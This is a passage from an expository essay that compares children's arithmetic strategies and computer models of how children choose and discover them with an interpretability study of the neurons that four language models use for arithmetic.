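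The two grades contained different children, so this study can't show whether any one child added strategies over time. Long-term records of how often the same children use decomposition and retrieval seem to be much scarcer than records of finger counting. The Swiss study groups decomposition and retrieval together as working without fingers.

Even at a single point in time, children vary widely in how much they use each strategy. Möhring, Moll and Szubielska (2024), in *Unpacking associations among children’s spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies*, gave 183 children aged six to eight a set of 20 problems, including ones such as 9 + 26. They used decomposition on an average of 7.5 problems, retrieval on 3.8 and counting on from one of the numbers on 3.6. But individual children's use of each strategy ranged from none of the problems to all 20, so the average mixture may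 describe very few of them.

In *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time*, Reeve, Gray and colleagues (2018) followed a group of children for longer, but they recorded solution times instead of strategies. They tested 164 Australian children on the same 12 single-digit sums four times between the ages of about six and eleven, then sorted the children into three groups by how much each child's times varied. The first group's times were fairly steady from the start and became steadier. The second group's times were very uneven at first but caught up with the first group's, and the third group's times stayed uneven.

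These groups differed in how fast they could recognise one, two or three dots and in how many two-digit sums they could solve at the end of the study, but not in the measures of memory and non-verbal intelligence. So children don't all follow the same path at different speeds.

Changes in solution times are harder to interpret as changes in strategy. A child's times would become steadier if she moved from a mixture of counting and retrieval to retrieval alone, but also if she kept counting and became very fast at it.

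### Children who continue to count accurately

Some children still count accurately on single-digit sums years after schools expect them to remember the answers. In *Is counting hindering learning?*, the study of third and fourth graders in Melbourne, 53 of the 166 children (32%) fell into a group the researchers call accurate min-counters. These children mixed strategies, using the min strategy on 38% of problems, retrieving the answer on 32% and using decomposition on 28%. When they used the min strategy, they got 94% of the problems right.

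Counting was a sensible choice for them. Their accuracy fell from 94% when they could choose their method to 58% when they had only three seconds per problem. They also chose retrieval mostly on the problems where it was likely to work. The more often they retrieved the answer to a problem when free to choose, the more often they got it right under the time limit, with a correlation of about 0.8. Some children may have needed more than three seconds to retrieve answers they knew, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

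The researchers cite Hopkins and Bayliss (2017), who found that 35% of 200 Australian seventh graders were also accurate min-counters. The similar proportions suggest that many children keep counting this way for years. But the two studies tested different children, so we can't tell whether the third graders who count are the same ones who still count in seventh grade.

Hopkins and Russo (2017), in *Does (Problem-Based) Practice Always Make Proficient?*, found accurate min-counters in every grade they tested at one Melbourne school, from 12 of 20 third graders to 6 of 21 sixth graders. They then had six pupils solve the same 36 single-digit problems each day for up to 15 school days. Three were accurate min-counters and three already relied mostly on retrieval.

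If counting out an answer helps a child remember it, this practice should have increased retrieval. Of the three children who already relied on retrieval, two correctly retrieved about 0.7 and 1.4 more answers with each session, while the third retrieved slightly fewer over time. None of the three accurate min-counters showed a reliable increase, but one of them made so many counting mistakes during the study that she no longer fitted the group, so that result depends on two children. Fifteen days may also be too short to detect slow learning.

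Hopkins and Russo suggest that accurate min-counters may need to be more certain than other children before they state an answer from memory. The larger Melbourne study gives this idea some support. Its accurate min-counters retrieved only 32% of answers when they had a free choice, yet they got 58% right when they had to hurry. Some of them may have known more answers than they were willing to trust, although a few could have counted or used decomposition within three seconds. Hopkins and Russo also point out that the children may have been in the habit of counting, and they couldn't tell from their study whether habit or caution was the reason.

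## Computer simulations of how children choose and discover strategies

A child who goes on counting for years may want to be very sure before she states an answer from memory. Siegler built this caution into a computer simulation of how children choose among strategies. The simulation had no process for working out which strategy was best, but with practice it came to use each one mostly on the problems that suited it. It couldn't invent new strategies, and researchers still disagree about how children do, including how much a child has to understand about addition beforehand and whether her memory contains anything that corresponds to "the min strategy."

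### Remembering an answer or working it out

In Siegler and Shrager's 1984 version, a child always tries to remember the answer first and works it out only if that fails. Siegler's 1988 version is more general, because the child chooses among retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one instead of always trying retrieval first.

Both versions assume that a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, including wrong ones. For example, it may link 5 + 3 to 6, 7 and 9 as well as 8. Each link has a strength, and the set of links for one problem is called its distribution of associations. The distribution is peaked if the right answer has most of the strength, and flat if the strength is spread across several answers.

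When the simulation tries retrieval, it picks an answer at random, with stronger answers more likely:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{\text{strength of that answer}}{\text{total strength of all answers to the problem}}$$

In Siegler's example, the link from 2 + 1 to 3 has a strength of 0.80 and the strengths of all the links from 2 + 1 add up to 1.00, so the simulation retrieves 3 with a probability of 80%. It then compares the strength of the retrieved answer with a threshold called the confidence criterion. The simulation outputs the answer if its strength exceeds the criterion. Otherwise, it chooses a strategy again, and continues until it has an answer to output.

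The criterion makes stated answers more accurate than retrieved ones. To see by how much, suppose the strengths for 2 + 1 are 0.80 for 3 and 0.10 each for 2 and 4, and the strengths for 3 + 5 are 0.30 for 8, 0.25 for 7, 0.20 for 6, 0.15 for 9 and 0.10 for 5. In later versions of the model, the criterion varies at random between 0 and 1, so an answer with a strength of 0.80 passes 80% of the time. A single attempt at retrieval then goes as follows.

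| | 2 + 1 (peaked) | 3 + 5 (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retrieving the right answer | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of retrieving an answer and stating it | 66% | 22.5% |
| Share of stated answers that are right | 97% | 40% |

The simulated child therefore counts more often on 3 + 5 than on 2 + 1, without judging that 3 + 5 is hard.

The simulation uses the same rule to choose among strategies, so the probability of choosing a strategy is its strength divided by the total strength of all strategies. If the two counting strategies had a strength of 4 each and retrieval had 2, the simulation would try retrieval 20% of the time. A strategy gains strength by being fast and accurate on the current problem and on problems in general. For a new problem, its strength depends only on how fast and accurate it has been on other problems.

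A new strategy has no record, so the simulation would almost never try it. Siegler dealt with this by giving each new strategy "novelty points" that fade as it builds up a record. He justified the points with Piaget's idea that people like to exercise abilities they have just acquired.

### Why counting from one survives on 5 + 5

Like young children, Siegler's simulation came to use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. He had modeled the extra difficulty of counting from a number above one by making each such count slower and more likely to go wrong.

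A simplified calculation shows why this extra difficulty matters on some problems and not on others. Suppose that a count in the min strategy costs *h* times as much, in time and errors together, as a count that starts from one. The min strategy is then the cheaper one whenever

$$h \times \text{smaller number} < \text{total}$$

On 9 + 1, the min strategy is better unless each of its counts takes more than ten times as much effort as a count from one. The limit is two times for doubles such as 5 + 5 and higher for all other problems. A child for whom *h* is 2.5 should therefore count from one on 5 + 5 and 5 + 4 but use the min strategy on 5 + 3. As she gets better at counting from larger numbers, *h* falls and the min strategy becomes better on more problems.

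The simulation only records how each strategy has turned out and chooses among them in proportion to their strength, so it still sometimes uses the worse strategy. This reproduces the finding that a single child varies her methods. On 5 + 5, retrieval eventually overtakes both kinds of counting.

### Accurate counting ends its own use

Each time the simulation produces an answer, it strengthens the link between the problem and that answer, regardless of how it found the answer. In this model, a child who miscounts 3 + 5 and says "seven" strengthens the link between 3 + 5 and 7.

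According to Lieder and Griffiths (2017) in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, a later version of the model adds 0.06 to the strength of an answer's link when the answer is right and 0.03 when it is wrong. Suppose two children each count out a new problem ten times. The careful child gets it right nine times, which gives the right answer a strength of 0.54 and her one wrong answer 0.03. The other child gets it right six times, which gives the right answer a strength of 0.36 and the wrong ones a total of 0.12. With a random criterion, the careful child has a 51% chance of retrieving and stating the right answer on a single attempt, and the other child has a 27% chance.

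Retrieval is the fastest strategy, so once it is also accurate, the simulation uses it more and counts less. Siegler points out the irony that the better a child carries out a backup strategy such as counting, the sooner the child stops using it.

He supports this with the finding that children who carry out backup strategies accurately when adding, subtracting or reading words also tend to retrieve more answers correctly. But children who are good at one thing are often good at another, so this correlation would probably exist even if counting didn't help children remember answers.

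The mistakes children make are better evidence. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or they make a small slip and get 33. According to Siegler, these kinds of mistakes are also the most common when children retrieve answers from memory and when adults answer under time pressure. General ability wouldn't explain why someone trying to remember 8 × 4 comes up with 36 in particular.

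The simulation can recover from early mistakes if its backup strategy produces the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. In a multiplication version, the simulation got 8 of its first 10 answers to 8 × 9 wrong. By the end of training, it was right 99% of the time, because repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other number.

This account does not easily explain the accurate min-counters in the Melbourne studies, who count well and so should have stopped counting. In the model, the caution that Hopkins and Russo suggested would be a high confidence criterion. A child with a criterion of 0.90 would never state the answer to 2 + 1 from memory while its strength was 0.80. But every accurate count should strengthen the right answer, so a high criterion should only delay retrieval. If the same children do keep counting until seventh grade, the model probably needs another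 factor, such as habit.

### Testing whether choices fit the problem

Siegler's data, reproduced in Macmillan's textbook, show that four- and five-year-olds usually retrieved the answers to easy problems such as 2 + 2 and used visible strategies, such as counting from one, on harder problems such as 4 + 3. The more errors a problem produced, the more often children used a visible strategy on it. In the simulation, flat distributions account for this correlation because they lead to wrong answers when a child retrieves and also make her more likely to count.

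Observing children's free choices can't show how good those choices are, even though this pattern looks sensible. Suppose a child retrieves only the answers she knows well and counts on everything else. Retrieval will look nearly perfect and counting will look error-prone, although she would do much worse if she tried to retrieve the answers she now counts out. To judge her choices, researchers need to know how well each strategy would work on the problems where she avoids it.

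Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, introduced the choice/no-choice method to estimate each strategy's speed and accuracy fairly. People use whichever strategy they like in the choice condition, but must use one particular strategy on every problem in each no-choice condition. Researchers can then compare the speed and accuracy measured in the no-choice conditions with the strategies people choose freely.

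In three experiments, 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds multiplied large numbers in their heads, with pencil and paper, or with a calculator. Differences in speed and accuracy between the strategies best predicted how often people chose each one on a given problem. Features of the problem also had some independent influence. People did better when they could choose their strategy than when they couldn't, which wouldn't have happened if they had chosen at random.

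All three results agree with the predictions of Siegler's model, but the participants were adults and their strategies were easy to enforce. A researcher can take away a calculator but can't make a child retrieve the answer to 8 + 6 from memory, or be certain that she has. The Melbourne researchers' three-second limit is only a rough workaround for this problem.

### Weighing accuracy against time

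In Siegler's simulation, good choices emerge from a record of past results. Lieder and Griffiths approached the problem from the other end and asked how a rational person would choose if thinking takes time. They define the value of using a strategy *s* on a problem as

$$\text{value}(s) = E[\text{reward} - \gamma \times \text{time}]$$

where *E* means the average to be expected and γ is how much a second is worth. Their simulated child learns to predict a strategy's accuracy and speed from features of the problem. For addition, the features are the two numbers and the strength of the strongest association in memory.

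In their settings, each count takes half a second and has a 4% chance of going wrong, and a right answer is worth 100 seconds. On 4 + 1, counting-all takes ten counts. The chance that all ten go right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the strategy is worth about 66 − 5 = 61 seconds. The min strategy takes one count and is worth 96 − 0.5 = 95.5 seconds. If retrieval takes half a second, it is better than the min strategy only when it has more than a 96% chance of being right.

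On 5 + 4, the min strategy takes four counts and is worth about 83 seconds, so a child should retrieve the answer once her chance of being right is above about 83%. This threshold depends on how well she could do by counting.

Lieder and Griffiths simulated 200 children solving 1,000 problems each. The simulated children began with only retrieval and counting-all. The researchers added shortcut-sum after 90 problems and the min strategy after 95, because real children had taken about that long to discover them. Since the researchers supplied these strategies, the simulation explains how children choose strategies but not how they discover them.

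The simulated children's use of each strategy changed much as real children's does over the first three grades. Counting-all became more common and then declined, the min strategy partly replaced it, and retrieval eventually became the most common strategy. The simulated children also learned to use retrieval more on the problems where they did well. The correlation between retrieval use and performance rose from −0.11 over the first 500 problems to 0.28 over the last 500. After some practice with problems such as 24 + 3, they used the min strategy more on ordinary problems, as the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study had.

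The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which were necessary. Without the features of the problem, the simulated children went straight from counting-all to retrieval, skipping the strategies in between. The same happened when the model selected strategies for accuracy alone. The second result is puzzling, because with these settings the likely errors from an extra count weigh about eight times as much as the extra time, so accuracy alone should favour the min strategy. The model starts with low estimates of how well unfamiliar strategies work, which may be part of the explanation.

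The match with children doesn't show that they choose in this way, since a later version of Siegler's model reproduced the same trends about as well. Lieder and Griffiths object mainly that the later version needs someone to sort problems into types beforehand and that it learns only from whether an answer was right. The second objection seems doubtful, because in Siegler's own descriptions strategies gain strength from speed as well as accuracy.

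Lieder and Griffiths also found a situation where the way Siegler's model combines a strategy's records seems to fail. They asked 100 adults to play a banker who lends money to one of two companies. On half of the problems, the best strategy was to go by the single most reliable rating, and on the other half it was to weigh all the ratings. The adults' decisions agreed with the better strategy 76% of the time. Siegler's rule did no better than chance, because it multiplies a strategy's record on one type of problem by its overall record, and the overall record interfered with the choice. But Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that the adults may have used some other strategy that worked on both types. Versions of Siegler's model also fitted people's choices better than Lieder and Griffiths' model did on data from an earlier experiment with investments.

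### How SCADS proposes new strategies and rejects bad ones

Shrager and Siegler (1998) extended the earlier simulations with SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation), which can also discover strategies. It starts with retrieval and counting-all and must find the others.

Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes how it works. The simulation has a limited amount of attention. While a strategy is new, carrying it out correctly takes most of that attention. As the strategy becomes automatic, attention becomes available for looking over the record of what the simulation did on the previous problem, and two rules operate on this record:

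- If some of the steps repeat work, delete one set of them.
- If a strategy does better when its steps come in a particular order, make a version that always uses that order.

A child who solves 3 + 5 by counting-all counts every finger twice, once while raising it and once for the total. If she drops the repeated counting, she counts just once from one to eight, which is the shortcut-sum strategy. Counting up to the first number is also unnecessary, because she already knows where that count will end. If she skips it and always starts with the larger number, she is using the min strategy.

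The same rules can produce nonsense, such as a strategy that counts the first number twice and ignores the second, which would give 6 for 3 + 5. SCADS therefore checks each proposed strategy against what Siegler and Shrager call a goal sketch, a basic understanding of what addition has to do. An acceptable strategy must represent both numbers and include both in the total. SCADS discards proposals that fail this check, without trying them.

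Shrager and Siegler added the check because Siegler and Jenkins had seen children discover several correct strategies over 30 sessions and no incorrect ones. A learner who tried random changes should sometimes have found a bad method and used it for a while. Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) had argued in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms* that simple learning from results explains why children's methods vary so much, but not why the variation stays within sensible limits. They thought children must also have some metacognition, the ability to think about their own thinking.

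According to Shrager and Siegler, SCADS behaves like children in at least eight ways. For example, it discovers the same strategies in the same order, without having failed first, and rarely uses a new strategy until harder problems make its advantage larger. Shrager and Siegler designed the simulation to reproduce these findings, so the similarities are less impressive than they sound. Hansen and colleagues also point out that its strategies replace one another much faster than children's do.

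The goal sketch has attracted the most criticism. A child needs to know a lot about addition to tell a sound strategy from a flawed one, and SCADS has this knowledge from the start. Siegler and Kevin Crowley found some evidence that children have it too. In a 1994 study, five-year-olds who hadn't yet discovered the min strategy watched someone use it and rated it above an incorrect strategy.

In *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006) tested this with 20 kindergartners and got a different result. If children have a goal sketch, they should recognise counting-on as correct even if they don't use it themselves, but the children's judgements didn't support this prediction. The researchers concluded that a child needs a real advance in her understanding of addition before she can judge or learn such a strategy. Twenty children is a small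 sample, but if young children can't recognise a good strategy, this kind of filter can't be what keeps them from using bad ones.

### Discovery without a filter

Hansen and colleagues argue that children don't need the filter because they build new strategies out of things they already do well, and so rarely invent bad ones.

Their simulation has no list of strategies. At each moment it knows only how many fingers are up and which number word it produced last, and it chooses among five actions:

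- produce as many fingers as the first number
- produce as many fingers as the second number
- count all the raised fingers
- raise one more finger and say the next number
- give the last number said as the answer

The simulation first tries to remember the whole sum, using the same memory model as SCADS, and starts choosing actions only if this fails. It can also remember the result of a smaller task. A child who has often counted out three fingers can put up three at once and say "three". The familiar strategies then appear as different sequences of the five actions. On 2 + 3 they look like this:

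| Sequence | Actions |
|---|---|
| Counting-all | Count out two fingers; count out three more; count them all; answer "five" |
| Shortcut-sum | Count out two fingers; one more, "three"; one more, "four"; one more, "five"; answer "five" |
| Min strategy | Put up three fingers at once; one more, "four"; one more, "five"; answer "five" |
| "Retrieve larger, then sum" | Put up three fingers at once; count out two more; count them all; answer "five" |

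Counting-all and shortcut-sum differ only in what the simulated child does after saying "two". She usually starts on the other number, as she learned to do, but sometimes she follows her older habit of reciting numbers in order and continues with "three". Hansen and colleagues gave the simulation a weak preference for continuing, which was enough to produce shortcut-sum.

The simulation learns by trial and error. Each action in each situation has a score, which the simulation turns into a probability with the same formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. It also keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After moving from one situation to the next, it calculates

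$$\delta = r + V(\text{new situation}) - V(\text{old situation})$$

where *r* is any reward it has just received. If δ is positive, things turned out better than expected, and the simulation becomes more likely to choose that action there again. Because time has a cost, it gradually comes to favour shorter sequences. It starts from a strategy that works and changes its preferences a little at a time, which keeps it from making many mistakes on the way.

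Averaged over 100 runs, the simulation moved from counting-all towards the min strategy at about the same time as children do, and got 13.4% of answers wrong, compared with 15% for the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because the simulation solved only the ten problems with totals up to 5, and the children's problems were often larger.

The kinds of mistakes matter more, because Shrager and Siegler had predicted that trial and error would lead to conceptual mistakes such as counting one number twice. Hansen and colleagues found none of these. Nearly all the mistakes they classified came from retrieving a wrong answer or counting past the right one. But they classified only the most common sequences, which covered just over half of the mistakes, so the rest could include a few conceptual ones.

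The usual explanation of shortcut-sum, which SCADS assumes, is that the child keeps a second tally so that she knows when to stop. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, she counts until she reaches a number that feels right. Both explanations predict more mistakes when the second number is larger, since a longer count gives her more chances to lose the tally or stop at the wrong number. But if she stops by recognition, she should sometimes count past the answer while she is still learning. Siegler and Jenkins reported that children occasionally did this, but didn't say how often.

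The simulation still needs prior knowledge, which the researchers now supply by setting its starting preferences by hand, including the tendency to carry on counting. This is easier to justify than a filter, since children learn to recite numbers before they learn to add. But the simulation doesn't show whether a child with somewhat different habits would also avoid bad strategies.

### Starting from what the teacher showed

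In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica also use no filter, but they think the explanation lies in how adults teach addition. They treat a strategy as a short program made of simple instructions: count a certain number of steps from a starting point, compare two numbers, or do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. The min strategy compares the two numbers and counts on from the larger.

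The simulated child has to work out which program is best, which she does by a form of Bayesian inference:

$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{experience}) \propto P(\text{program}) \times P(\text{experience} \mid \text{program})$$

The first term on the right favours programs with few instructions, and the second favours programs that give accurate answers quickly. Longer counts take more time and go wrong more often, so the second term also favours programs that count less.

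This model failed when the researchers first ran it. It began by counting on from the first number, which takes only one instruction, and then moved to the min strategy. It never used counting-all or shortcut-sum, which children use first.

Giles and colleagues then added a teaching phase, in which the simulated child tries to reproduce what her teacher did. Teachers usually demonstrate counting-all, so during this phase the model favours programs that take about as long as counting-all. It favours speed only afterwards, when she practises alone. On 2 + 4, counting-all takes 12 counts, shortcut-sum 6, counting on from the first number 4, and the min strategy 2. The model moved through them in this order. Shortcut-sum follows counting-all because it is simpler and faster but still fits the teacher's example better than the shorter strategies do. The min strategy comes last because it needs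 extra instructions to compare the numbers, which are worthwhile only once they save enough counting. The conference paper on the model, *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, reports the same order whether the pressure is for speed or for accuracy.

The model has every child pass through a stage of counting on from the first number even when it is the smaller one, but Hansen and colleagues note that children rarely do this. Their own simulation avoids this stage because its "retrieve larger, then sum" sequence trains it to start with the larger number before it learns to count on.

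Some children in Siegler and Jenkins's study realised that they were adding in a new and more efficient way, although others didn't notice any change. Giles and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that there is no evidence of metacognition in children's discoveries. They also go too far in arguing that models which rely on metacognition can't explain why practice matters. Practice matters in SCADS, which is one of these models, because a strategy has to become automatic before the simulation can devote attentional resources to improving it.

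The first, failed run may be the most useful result. A learner who wants a fast and simple way to add has no reason to begin with counting-all, so the order in which children acquire strategies probably depends partly on what adults show them. The model explains less about why a child who knows the min strategy still counts from one on 5 + 5.

### Whether a strategy is a stored unit or a label

In Siegler's simulations, including SCADS, each strategy has its own strength and record, and the simulation normally selects a whole strategy before starting on the problem. Hansen and colleagues' simulation has no strength for the min strategy, only preferences about what to do next in each situation. The researchers apply the label "min strategy" to a sequence of actions after it has happened.

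The "retrieve larger, then sum" sequence made up 13% of the simulation's trials, but nobody seems to have reported it in children. Children may not use it. But Siegler and Jenkins would not have recorded it separately even if it was common, because they classified a trial as counting-all whenever a child put up fingers for each number and then counted them together, whether or not she had counted while putting them up.

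Siegler came to a similar conclusion about a different task. He and Elsbeth Stern gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can answer immediately if she notices that the last two numbers cancel. From the children's behaviour, answer times and explanations, they identified five strategies. But Siegler and Roberto Araya's simulation of the results needed only two, calculating from left to right and using the shortcut. The other three patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted the calculation at different points. For example, if the shortcut interrupted after the simulated child had added 18 and 5, she seemed to have a separate strategy of adding and then undoing the addition.

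This simulation also shows how a child's explanation can lag behind what she does. Almost 90% of the children began answering too fast to have calculated, but still said that they had. In the simulation, a child can report the shortcut only after she has used it enough, which takes longer than for slower strategies because the shortcut is so quick.

The best argument for stored units is how readily children apply a strategy to new problems. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, the effect of the large problems carried over to ordinary ones. If the min strategy has a single overall strength, success on 24 + 3 makes a child more likely to use it on 7 + 4. Hansen and colleagues' simulation learns its preferences for each problem separately, so what it discovers on 1 + 4 doesn't carry over to 2 + 3. They didn't simulate the large problems. They suggest that a neural network could share what it learns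 across problems, so the weakness may be in this version and not in the idea of building strategies from smaller steps.

Both views could be partly right. A child might first put a sequence together step by step, then store it as a unit after using it many times, much as she learns to put up three fingers without counting them. On either view, she takes one step after another and gets an answer from the finished sequence. This is relevant to whether children have any counterpart to a language model's heuristics, whose partial answers combine.

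Researchers could test the two views on video recordings like the ones Siegler and Jenkins made. They would record every finger movement and number word in order, rather than assign one strategy to each trial. If children choose whole strategies, they should rarely switch partway through a problem. If they choose step by step, mixtures such as "retrieve larger, then sum" should appear regularly, especially in the weeks before a child first uses the min strategy.

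## The bag-of-heuristics study of four language models

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic by following an algorithm, like the column addition children learn at school, or by recalling sums memorised from their training data. They concluded that the four models they studied do something in between, which they call a bag of heuristics. There is good evidence that the neurons they identified produce the answers, but weaker evidence that each neuron follows a neat rule.

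### The problems and the models

The researchers tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without giving them extra training in arithmetic. The models had to add, subtract, multiply or divide two whole numbers from 0 to 300, dropping any remainder from division (45 ÷ 4 is 11). Every answer had to be a single token, which excluded negative answers and large ones.

The models differed greatly in how many problems they got right:

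| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J look competent at division mainly because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

To find the parts of each model that produce correct answers, the researchers used only problems that the model got right. This excluded few of Llama3-8B's subtraction problems but 96% of Pythia's. The results for Pythia therefore describe how it subtracts when it gets the answer right, which could differ from how it usually subtracts.

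### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

The researchers used activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter. For each attention head and MLP, they patched the activation from a problem such as "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =" and measured the effect on the probabilities of both answers, 38 and 158:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

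where $P$ is a probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3. The first fraction is then 4, the second is 2, and the effect is 3. Parts with a large average effect over many problems belong to the circuit.

In Llama3-8B, the calculation has roughly three stages. First, the MLP in the first layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. On this problem, 226 would activate the first neuron and 68 the second.

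Next, a few attention heads copy this information to the equals sign. Three heads do this for all four operations. One copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20.

Finally, the MLPs in the second half of the model turn this information into an answer. To see where the answer first appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict it from the model's vectors at each layer and position. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

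### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means

To check the circuit, the researchers ablated everything outside it and measured how much support for the right answer was left. They divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, a ratio they call NL. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $c$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced by its average. $NL(M)$ is always 1 here, because the researchers used only problems the model got right. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than the averages scores 0.

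The circuit in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as accounting for 96% of the model's performance, but it doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20, so that NL is 0.95. If NL is 0.30 when every component's output is replaced by its average, the circuit's faithfulness on this problem is 0.93 even though its answer is wrong.

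A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit uses a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit using an equal mix of additions and an unrelated task, naming the object that a text had placed in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. But a circuit found using additions alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found using boxes alone scored 0.12 on the additions. The mixed circuit therefore combined two mechanisms.

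Within addition, Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit for sums of three numbers worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. This fits the claim that models use a mixture, but it means researchers can't use the 0.96 to tell whether a model uses a bag of heuristics, an algorithm, or some of each. They have to look at what the neurons do to find out.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

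Nikankin and colleagues next patched individual neurons in the second half of Llama3-8B. They kept the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. The circuit remained highly faithful. Across the 16 layers, this left 3,200 important neurons for each operation.

The study reports that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but this appears to overstate the difference. On average, two operations share 54% of all the important neurons that either one uses. If each operation has 3,200 such neurons, the two have about 2,240 in common. That is 70% of each set, which leaves about 30% unshared.

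The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to see what it responds to. They also used the logit lens, which converts a neuron's output vector directly into logits for the number tokens, to see how the neuron affects the answer. They found two kinds of neuron.

Some neurons are direct heuristics, which respond to a combination of both numbers and raise the logits of suitable answers. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Another activates when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and raises the logit of 0.

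Others are indirect heuristics, which respond to only one of the numbers and often don't favour any sensible answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 activates in additions with small numbers, but the tokens it favours most include 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think these neurons provide information for later layers to use.

Their phrase "unordered combination" is therefore a little too strong. The direct heuristics add up in no particular order, but some of them probably depend on indirect heuristics in earlier layers.

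### Sorting the neurons by type

From the plots, the researchers identified five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron activates | Would it activate on 226 − 68 = 158? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval, such as a result from 150 to 180 | Yes |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as an even first number | Yes |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a result with 5 in the tens place | Yes |
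| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | No |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values, such as 4, 5 or 7 | No (division only) |

They then wrote a program to test each neuron against many versions of each type of heuristic. For example, 4,216 subtractions with numbers up to 300 fit the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". The program finds the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. If at least 60% do, the neuron matches the rule. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output gives to the right answer, so a neuron has to promote the right answer as well as activate.

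For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one heuristic. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest, but suggest these may follow rules people haven't recognised.

The same 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Results from 150 to 180 make up about 9% of the subtractions, so a neuron that activated at random would have an overlap of about 9% with that rule, and an overlap of 60% is strong evidence of a match. But the first number is even in half of the subtractions, so a random neuron would already have an overlap of about 50% with that rule. The researchers chose the threshold by manually estimating the number of false matches, because nobody knows the true type of any neuron. The figure of 91% partly reflects this choice.

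Even a neuron that matches a rule may not follow it exactly. The researchers labelled one subtraction neuron "result divisible by 8", but the ten answers it promotes most strongly, such as 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16.

A separate search supports some of the types more than others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's output on each sum, then scored how well this contribution separated sums with a given property from sums without it, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

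For each of the ten possible last digits, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from other sums very well. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. The neurons for tens digits were less precise and may respond to the approximate size of the sum.

They also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none except for 2 and 5, where the remainder depends only on the last digit. For 3, 7 and 9, even the best neurons were close to chance. This is good evidence for heuristics about last digits and approximate size, but it casts doubt on some of the remainder heuristics, at least in addition. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because they used different model versions, number ranges and measures.

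### Switching off the heuristics

To test whether the neurons they had sorted affect the answers, Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one heuristic, such as "the first number is even". They then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. It had previously answered all 200 correctly. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit than on the others. Because the same neurons were off for both sets, the difference can't be due simply to the model having fewer working neurons.

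On the problems that fit, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, so the model still got about two-thirds of them right. The researchers give two reasons for this. Some neurons don't activate on every problem that fits their heuristic, so switching them off makes no difference on problems where they were already inactive. And each problem fits several unrelated heuristics, so the others still support the right answer.

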